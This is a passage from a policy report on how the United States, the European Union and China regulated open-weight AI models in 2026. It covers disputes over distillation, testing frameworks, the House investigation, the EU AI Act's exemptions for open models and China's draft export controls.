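In public, officials complained more about theft than misuse. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the administration alleged that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable but defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that crossed the line into theft. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early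 to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's models.

The alleged copying of Fable would have had to happen quickly, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 only five weeks before Kimi K3 came out and switched it off for part of that time. The dates limit how much of Kimi K3 could have come from Fable, but they do not disprove the charge, because a developer can use another model's answers late in training.

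Distillation is also separate from open release. A Chinese company could distill an American model and keep the result closed, or train a model without distillation and publish it. By focusing on theft, the White House could threaten Moonshot without criticising the open-weight models that American companies were using.

### The industry letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations replied to the talk of a ban in a letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, argues that open weights let organisations match a cheap model to each routine task and save the most expensive ones for hard problems. It says they also let customers avoid depending on one supplier and keep what they learn by adapting a model. The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".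 They asked officials to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws and contracts, without restricting distillation in general.

The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see. The threat of a ban on Chinese models prompted the letter, but it never mentions China.

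Many signatories had money at stake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) points out that the model developers on the list, such as Meta and Mistral, already publish weights. Hugging Face distributes them, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. CrowdStrike is a more surprising signatory, since it had published the tests that found security flaws in DeepSeek's code. Its distrust of one Chinese model evidently did not stop it from opposing restrictions on open weights.

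OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend, according to The Next Web, leaving Anthropic as the only major American AI developer that had not. David Sacks accused the company of trying to "kneecap open source". The investor Bill Gurley thought open weights simply competed with its business.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good.

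Amodei described two main fears and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would address neither. The first was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army, so the danger exists whether or not it publishes the weights. The second was that criminals or terrorists would use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open-weight models may be riskier here because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but the ban would restrict legitimate American companies, which are unlikely to be the attackers.

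He proposed three other measures:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
- Require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, while exempting weaker ones from start-ups and universities.

Amodei agreed with the industry letter about access, customers' control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. As an example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

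This is the most important disagreement between the two documents, though they partly address different risks. The letter's case for defenders is about computer security, where a company can install a fix within days, and it does not discuss biology, where a population has no equivalent fix. Someone could accept the letter's argument for hacking and Amodei's for engineered viruses. Neither document offers measurements that would settle which danger should decide the policy.

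Amodei's testing proposal would also be harder on open-weight models than on closed ones. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters, monitor customers and try again. Those fixes are of little use to a developer who plans to publish the weights. The same test could therefore stop many more open releases than closed ones. That might be the right result if the danger is real, but opponents can fairly describe the proposal as a de facto ban on the most capable open-weight models. Amodei answers that testing should show whether open-weight models are riskier, and points to research that may make them safer.

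Anthropic's commercial interests also count against its position, since it sells access to closed models and the White House had named it as the victim of Moonshot's copying. The Next Web noted that in June Anthropic had argued against restricting a capability already available elsewhere. But its June and July positions are consistent, because a company can want to sell a model it controls without thinking that everyone should be able to download one.

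### The August testing framework

President Trump signed an executive order on 3 June that called for a framework for testing advanced models before release. Officials showed the resulting framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on 4 August. It lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted.

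The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The government decided not to publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes smaller developers' objection that the secrecy could give favoured companies a head start. The secrecy also makes it hard for small developers of open weights to prepare for tests that may later apply to them.

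A voluntary scheme was unlikely to reach Moonshot, which has no reason to seek Washington's approval. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. By August, the government had a testing scheme for closed models, which their developers could still change, but not for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

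### The House investigation

Congress was acting separately. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, published on 16 April 2026, described AI as central to the rivalry between the United States and China. Two weeks later, that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee began their joint investigation of American companies, starting with Airbnb and with Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere had reportedly built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model.

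The chairmen softened their language as the investigation continued. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), they wrote that firms using Chinese models were importing "an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". By late July, when they questioned the delivery company DoorDash, they still called dependence on Chinese models a national-security concern, but they accepted the business reasons for using them, such as cost and customisation. Their letter, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), also asks for stronger American alternatives and for safeguards suited to sensitive uses.

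In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee open with a comparison to Huawei, but argue that a model is harder to remove than telephone equipment because someone can download it once, rename it and build it into other products. Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment required a $5 billion federal programme, even though the carriers knew which radios to take down. The committees also warn that cheap models may not stay cheap, as some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

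One of the two pieces of security evidence in the foreword is a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports described an attacker using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breaches are closer to a real focusing event than anything in July because they did harm and involved a developer of open weights. But a tool can reach a DeepSeek model through a hosted service, so the choice of model alone does not show that the attack depended on downloaded weights.

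The other is a report by an unnamed American developer that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as hacking. But a five-month gap is only slightly smaller than six, and it fits the British estimate of four to seven months. The committees' stronger point is that anyone can download the Chinese model and, by their estimate, strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

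Smalley (2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They include an American open-weight programme, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The committees would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A company like Airbnb could still use Qwen for customer service under these recommendations.

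### Do official documents cite the incidents?

If incidents drive policy, we would expect officials to mention them when they act. The table pairs notable events with an official action that followed each one, but the sequence alone does not prove that the event caused the action.

| Event | Next relevant official action | Does the text cite the event? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, March 2023 | Senators' letter to Meta, June 2023 | Yes, the leak is a main subject |
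| LLaMA leak, March 2023 | Biden's executive order, October 2023 | No |
| Fake nude images of American pupils, from 2023 | Take It Down Act, signed May 2025 | No, and the law covers images from any AI model |
| DeepSeek's exposed database, January 2025 | House bill to remove DeepSeek's app from government devices, February 2025 | It names DeepSeek but not the exposure |
| Launch of Kimi K3, July 2026 | White House accusation against Moonshot, July 2026 | It names Moonshot, over alleged distillation |
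| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Testing framework, August 2026 | Unknown, as the text is unpublished, but the order behind it came before the breach |
| South Korean bank breaches, autumn 2026 | House report, November 2026 | Yes, in the foreword |

The letter and the House report cite harm or a leak directly, but neither has legal force. The binding measures are less specific, but laws seldom explain what prompted them, so this is only weak evidence that incidents did not influence them. The Take It Down Act's sponsors often spoke about a Texas schoolgirl whose classmate had made fake nudes of her, though the statute doesn't mention her case. The law punishes people who publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. It therefore regulates images, although the well-documented harm that led to it came from image models. The proposals about weights were prompted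 by unproven dangers.

The Hugging Face breach was probably the clearest focusing event of the period, since it was sudden and harmful and suggested that worse could follow. It did not lead to a limit on open weights, and it shouldn't have, because closed models caused the breach.

### State laws and the September accord

The states have regulated the developers of the most advanced models without separating open from closed models. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deployment under the law, so publishing weights requires the same disclosures as launching a chatbot. Developers must also describe how they protect unreleased weights, which implies that some weights will be released, and the law gives the state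 no power to stop publication.

SB 53 also uses a version of marginal risk. A developer need not count the danger from information that people can already find in much the same form in a source other than an AI model, such as a textbook. If the information is available only from another company's open-weight model, the danger still counts. This partly avoids the problem of each release making the next one look harmless.

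New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have blocked some open releases, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final law closer to California's. Neither state can easily enforce its law against a Chinese developer with no office or assets in the United States.

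The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, also places no limits on publishing weights, as far as its terms are known. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights, are among them. An auditor could criticise a company's plan to release a model, but both commitments apply equally to open and closed developers.

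### Rivalry, lobbying, staff and public opinion

Perceived danger is only one possible reason for these decisions, and rivalry with China best explains whose models officials singled out. The accusations, the procurement bills and the House investigation all concern Chinese developers, although anyone can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too. Rivalry also explains why the same politicians want more open release at home. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Someone worried mainly about misuse would have little reason to combine those aims.

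But rivalry can also delay action. The administration held back the DeepSeek listing to protect relations with Beijing, and President Xi visited the White House in late September. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. CTB with Zhou Zhou found no such listing of open-weight developers in the two months before mid-October.

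The evidence on lobbying is less clear. An anonymous Axios source claimed that leading AI developers or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban, and Brockman said he had not discussed banning Chinese open models with the administration. Any campaign for a ban has so far failed, while supporters of open weights got most of what they asked for. The August framework exempted open models 11 days after the industry letter, though officials may have decided on the exemption before the letter.

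Staff changes explain when the old proposals returned better than they explain why none of the stronger measures had passed by the autumn. Opponents of restrictions had left government by July, and the proposals came back, as Kingdon would expect. But if their presence in government had been the main obstacle, at least one of the stronger measures should have passed. Sacks remained influential from outside government, and many businesses now had their own reasons to object.

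There is little sign that public opinion decided policy. Polls commissioned by SB 1047's supporters found majorities in favour, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Polls on open-sourcing powerful models found more opposition than support, yet the federal government encouraged open release in 2025 and exempted it in 2026. Attention also faded quickly. On 24 September, only two months after Kimi K3 had dominated the news, Hedlin wrote that policy on open weights had received surprisingly little attention.

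Together, these explanations suggest that perceived danger put open weights on the agenda, while rivalry with China determined the targets and business interests limited the response. This judgement rests on a handful of decisions, most made in private. Internal documents could change it, particularly if they showed that officials feared attacks but talked publicly about theft because it was easier to argue.

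### What stands in the way of a ban

A ban on publishing weights would probably face a free-speech challenge, and no court has settled how the First Amendment applies. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, prompt court review must be available, and the government must justify a refusal. A licensing office that could delay a decision for a year would probably violate those rules.

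A company could challenge restrictions on downloading model weights from abroad by arguing that the weights are "informational materials". The emergency-powers law behind many American sanctions, and behind the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers, does not let the president block imports of such materials. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to stop President Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok.

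Congress can go further than the president. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted the government's concern about data collection, but that reasoning would apply much better to DeepSeek's app than to its downloaded weights.

Existing copies are a practical obstacle to banning a model. In 2024 the government banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and stopped its updates, which soon made installed copies much less useful. A model keeps working without updates, so officials would have to find it inside other products, including some whose makers may not know which model a supplier used.

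A sudden ban on Chinese models would also be expensive for businesses. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent a year later. The figure is global and includes hosted use, so it is a poor guide to how many American firms would need to replace a downloaded model. But the House committees themselves found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. Many firms would therefore have to buy closed American models, which is why Sacks and others suspect that closed developers would gain most from a ban.

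### Narrower tools

Without a general ban, officials have concentrated on places where they already have power.

**Hosting rules.** The order considered in 2025 would have made companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches. Suppose a host earns $2 million a year from one model and sees a 1 per cent yearly chance of a breach costing $500 million. Its expected liability is

*0.01 × $500 million = $5 million*

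so it would drop the model even though the rule allowed it. Customers who run the weights themselves would be unaffected. Some might move from a professional host to their own poorly secured servers, which could make a breach more likely.

The government can refuse to buy a product more easily than it can forbid others to use it. The No Adversarial AI Act, a 2025 bill described by MeriTalk, would keep federal agencies from using AI from companies like DeepSeek without special approval. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October 2026, would also cover software built on restricted models. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* describes a letter in which Senator Tom Cotton asked for a ban that included contractors, arguing that Chinese weights may contain backdoors that audits miss. Researchers had not verified any such backdoor in an advanced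 model by the end of 2025.

The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 goes furthest. CTB with Zhou Zhou reports that section 1651 would stop the Defense Department from buying or using models from ten Chinese developers. It would also cover "derivative models", including any fine-tuned, compressed, merged or distilled from a restricted one. This would prevent anyone from evading the ban by renaming a Chinese model, but it could be very hard to apply. No laboratory test can reliably prove that a contractor didn't train a small American model partly on text generated by Qwen. The provision was still a proposal in October.

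Procurement rules can also affect companies that sell mainly to the public. A software firm with one federal customer may stop using Chinese models everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions of its product.

**Action against distillation.** In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies described bulk subscriptions shared among developers and a grey market of intermediaries that hid where requests came from. They recommended defences for the targeted companies. Anthropic later reported that its own measures had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract, but had also reduced its revenue and caused some disruption to honest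 customers.

The government could extend the August framework to American open-weight models before their release, but it would need some way to reward participation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that would legally protect developers of American open weights. If this protection depended on passing outside tests, developers would have a reason to submit their models. The protection would also shift some of the losses from misuse from developers to victims, so the tests would need to be demanding.

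**Export controls on computing.** Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk of open weights if the government applies them at the right points. Chips are one such point, because a developer needs them before it has a model to publish. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November imposes licence requirements intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next major model, partly because American defences against distillation had improved. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

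A longer gap would give defenders more time. If closed models improve steadily and a new open-weight model is five months behind on the day it comes out, it falls further behind until its successor arrives. The average lag is the lag at release plus half the interval between releases:

*with releases every 6 months: 5 + 3 = 8 months*

*with releases every 12 months: 5 + 6 = 11 months*

Other developers' releases would fill part of that gap, so the gain would be less than three months unless the rule slowed all of them. Z.ai has also partly worked around the shortage. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times its size.

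## How the European Union and China have responded

American officials were still arguing about open weights at the end of 2026. By then the European Union had a law that covered open weights, and China had drafted export controls in October that would cover some of them. The EU and China both worry that a powerful model could help attackers. But they treat open release very differently, because the EU regulates models that developers offer in Europe, while China's draft regulates technology that leaves China.

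### What the EU's AI Act exempts

The AI Act became law in August 2024. It covers developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if they make a model available in the EU. It doesn't matter where the developer is based or whether the model is free. These developers have four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give documentation to companies that build on the model
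- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of open models can skip the first two duties, and those based outside the EU don't need a legal representative there. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The copyright duties remain because, according to the law's preamble, publishing weights reveals little about the training data.

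These exemptions do not apply when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

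A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in the main phase of training as six times the number of weights the model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. For two well-known open-weight models, that gives:

*Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25*

*DeepSeek V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24*

Meta's Llama model, released in July 2024, was trained with nearly four times the computing specified in the EU's threshold, but it caused little alarm. DeepSeek V3, the basis of the R1 model that alarmed governments six months later, used a third of the threshold amount. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient.

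The preamble to the AI Act says that early notice is especially valuable for models that a developer plans to publish, because enforcing the rules may be harder after release. But developers do not have to wait for permission after giving notice, so the EU, like the US, could learn that a model is dangerous and still see its weights published.

### What counts as open

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which licences count as open. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids sharing the model, or makes companies with very many users ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama does not seem to qualify. Newer licences that make large commercial users negotiate their own terms would have the same problem. Developers may still require credit, and may forbid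 some dangerous uses if the limits are narrow and fair.

The guidelines also say that someone who alters another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who posts an uncensored copy has no duties under this part of the law, though other laws may apply. The original developer has to consider such copies. The preamble lists the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that affect systemic risk.

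### How open models got their exemption

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament wanted to add some after ChatGPT became popular. In 2023 Hugging Face, GitHub and several other organisations argued that duties designed for companies with legal departments would burden volunteers and researchers who share their work. France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha.

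EU negotiators agreed on binding rules for AI models, with lighter rules for open ones. The preamble to the AI Act justifies the lighter rules mainly on the grounds that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and that they are transparent.

In February 2024, weeks after EU governments had endorsed the final text, Mistral announced that its best model would be closed and that it had formed a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the Parliament felt misled. The announcement gave critics a reason to doubt that lighter rules would produce a European company independent of American ones, though the arguments about volunteers and researchers did not depend on Mistral.

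### Enforcement and changes in 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek therefore has until then to bring R1 into compliance, while the duties applied to Kimi K3, released in July 2026, from the start. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The recall power is borrowed from product safety law and would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

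Four months is too short to judge the Commission by its fines. Its harder task will be collecting them from Chinese developers with no staff or assets in Europe. The Commission also relies on a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance. Mistral, OpenAI and Google were among the first to sign in 2025, but Meta refused, and the initial list included no Chinese company.

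The EU's recent changes to the AI Act have mainly concerned provisions other than the exemption for open models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and in May 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027 or later. After the scandal over Grok, they also agreed to ban AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent.

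### The wish for independence

Open weights appeal to European officials partly because they protect users from losing access to foreign models, a concern that hardly features in the American debate. Most of the AI that European companies and governments use comes from abroad, and a foreign supplier or its government can quickly cut off a hosted model, as the American order against Claude Fable 5 showed in June 2026. A hospital in Lyon that runs downloaded weights on its own computers does not face that risk.

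Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In its submission to the European Commission, the Centre for Future Generations warns that adopting them uncritically would replace one dependency with another. It estimates that the EU has 5 to 6 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75 per cent for the United States, and that Mistral's models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading models and cost more per token.

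The think tank mainly proposes using public purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year across the EU, to give European developers of open weights a steady market. It would favour their models in areas such as cybersecurity and public services, but it opposes a general rule that governments must buy open models, because closed ones are often better. It also wants developers to show more evidence of safety before publishing more capable models. At present each company decides for itself. The think tank notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models comparable to OpenAI's gpt-oss without presenting equivalent safety evaluations.

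These two aims can conflict. If the EU demanded a lot of evidence before release, Mistral would have to comply, but a Chinese company might publish its model anyway, and Europeans could download it. Strict rules could then leave Europe more dependent on Chinese models. This gives European officials a reason to regulate open release lightly, regardless of how dangerous they think it is.

### Why Beijing supports open weights

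On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Many people took this as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi next spoke about awareness of risk and the need to keep AI "secure and controllable", and ended with a warning about loss of control. The phrase Xi used for openness dates from a 2017 plan, which predates today's chatbots. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance openness and control.

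*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains why openness has suited China so far. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models on their own machines. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models, which reduces the country's reliance on Nvidia.

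Open release also helps China abroad. In July, 29 countries joined a new World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and free models are among the most useful things China can offer them. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Companies have their own motives. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had to publish its weights to be noticed, because American customers would not trust a paid service run from China.

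Webster doubts that Chinese officials worry much about what citizens would do with an uncensored model. People in China have to identify themselves to get online, so anyone who used a model to organise protests would still have to reach others through platforms the state watches. He thinks attacks on Chinese computer systems are a more likely reason for a crackdown on open models.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that even this danger is small, because few people have enough computing power to threaten China with a leading model and the United States already has better models. That argument has weakened since July. Attackers can rent computers, and British tests later in the year showed how cheaply Kimi K3.1 Pro could take over a simulated network.

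### The talks of summer 2026

Chinese scholars had been proposing limits for some time. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control at a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026. Developers would only have to register ordinary open models. The most advanced ones would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would not publish technology vital to national security, or would share it only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems.

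On 7 July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options went as far as barring public release. According to Cheung and Wang, officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national-security offence.

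Later that month the *Financial Times* described a narrower plan, which TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises. Foreigners could still use the most advanced models online but could no longer download their weights. The companies warned that this would slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad.

This plan would have suited a government that wanted foreign customers to use the models without holding copies of them, but it would have suited many of those customers much less. Airbnb, for example, could not keep its data on American servers if a model were available only through Alibaba's own service.

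*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, connects the talks to the growing hacking ability of Chinese models. But the *Financial Times* report also covered chip designs and foreign takeovers, which suggests that officials were at least as concerned about losing valuable technology.

Uren predicted in July that American and Chinese officials would soon end the supply of highly capable open-weight models. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights a few days later, and neither government stopped it.

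### What the October draft would restrict

On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Companies cannot export a prohibited technology, but they can apply for a licence to export a restricted one.

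The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three tests, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the top ten in the world.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | How the draft treats it |
|---|---|
| Export technology for AI that writes and varies malicious code | Prohibited |
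| Export a model trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category | Prohibited |
| Export a high-performance agent built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Prohibited |
| Export technology for finding software flaws with AI | Needs a licence |
| Install a restricted model on someone else's computers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Install a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
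| Publish restricted AI technology as open source | Gets an automatic licence |
| Share technology that is already public | Not covered |
| Sell access to a model through an API, app or website | Not covered |

The computing threshold would catch few Chinese models at first, because it is ten times the EU's and about 30 times what DeepSeek V3 needed. The number of weights matters more. 荣 names Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models with more than 2 trillion. The exclusion for public technology covers the published versions of the first two but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. It also covers DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion weights but ranks in the top ten, because its weights are already public.

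In this respect the draft is less strict with open models than with closed ones. A Western regulator worried about misuse would probably do the reverse, since closed models are easier to control. The Chinese rule makes more sense as a way to stop a foreign company from getting exclusive use of Chinese technology, which it couldn't get from weights that anyone can download.

The top-ten test will be awkward to apply. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, notes that the draft does not identify the rankings that count. Before exporting a model, companies have to judge for themselves whether the rules cover it, but outsiders usually rank models after release. Researchers at Chinese laboratories were also asking whether they could still train or run models on foreign-owned servers.

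A bigger uncertainty is whether the prohibition covers general-purpose models with strong hacking skills, which the ministry's explanation does not make clear. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. A program built only to write such code is easy to classify, but a general-purpose model like Kimi K3.1 Pro can also write it and has many ordinary uses. Applying the prohibition to such models could block most leading open releases, while limiting it to specialised tools would do little about the danger the spokesperson described.

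### From a ban on downloads to an automatic licence

Between July and October, officials went from discussing a ban on foreign downloads to offering automatic licences for open release. According to Xinhua's account of the ministry's briefing, a company gets its licence almost immediately after filing its papers. This is much looser than Chen Bing's proposal, which would require a real security assessment of the best open models.

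Companies seem to have influenced the change. 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes two lawyers who took part in the discussions. They said officials kept adjusting the AI criteria after the first draft and took up many of the companies' concerns. CCTV has an interest in making the process look reasonable, but the July reports and the October text also suggest that companies had an influence.

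One part of the policy took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. 玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out in the same period. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well over the draft's size limit.

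The public could comment until 15 November. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so registration is the only part in force.

Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is still allowing open release while making clear that it can stop it. That seems right. An automatic licence puts little burden on a company, but the company has to apply before it publishes the weights, and a government can't keep them from spreading after that. If officials later became alarmed, they could make the licence harder to get without writing a new law.

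Foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but they could lose access to later ones, and a model that nobody updates quickly falls behind. European officials who see open weights as protection against foreign governments therefore have to consider Beijing's decisions as well as Washington's.

### How the two approaches compare

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Models that developers offer in the EU | Technology that leaves China |
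| Main fears | Unsafe models and dependence on foreign suppliers | Loss of technology and data, and attacks on the state's systems |
| Effect of publishing weights | Fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | An automatic licence, then no control |
| Who carries the burden | Developers, through testing and paperwork | Chinese developers, and foreign users if officials refuse a release |
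| Position in early December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | A draft, with registration in force |

A company like Moonshot may have to comply with both Chinese and EU rules. It would have to register in Beijing before publishing a model and, if training used more than 10^25 operations, also give the European Commission a risk assessment. Neither government would automatically see what the other had learned, although both say they worry about hacking and loss of control.

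Neither the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models nor China's draft followed a known attack with an open-weight model. The European Parliament acted after the launch of ChatGPT, a closed product. The Grok scandal, which also involved a closed model, led to a ban on a harmful use.

On China, 荣 gives most weight to Manus, a start-up whose AI agent became famous in 2025. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese officials began investigating within two weeks and ordered the companies to undo the deal in April 2026. They were alarmed that an American company had nearly acquired Chinese technology, though the case involved no misuse or published weights. This helps explain why the registration rule covers changes of ownership. The Commerce Ministry calls the new list routine and says it is not aimed at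 any country. A scholar quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report by the state newspaper Global Times, said the list would keep others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work.

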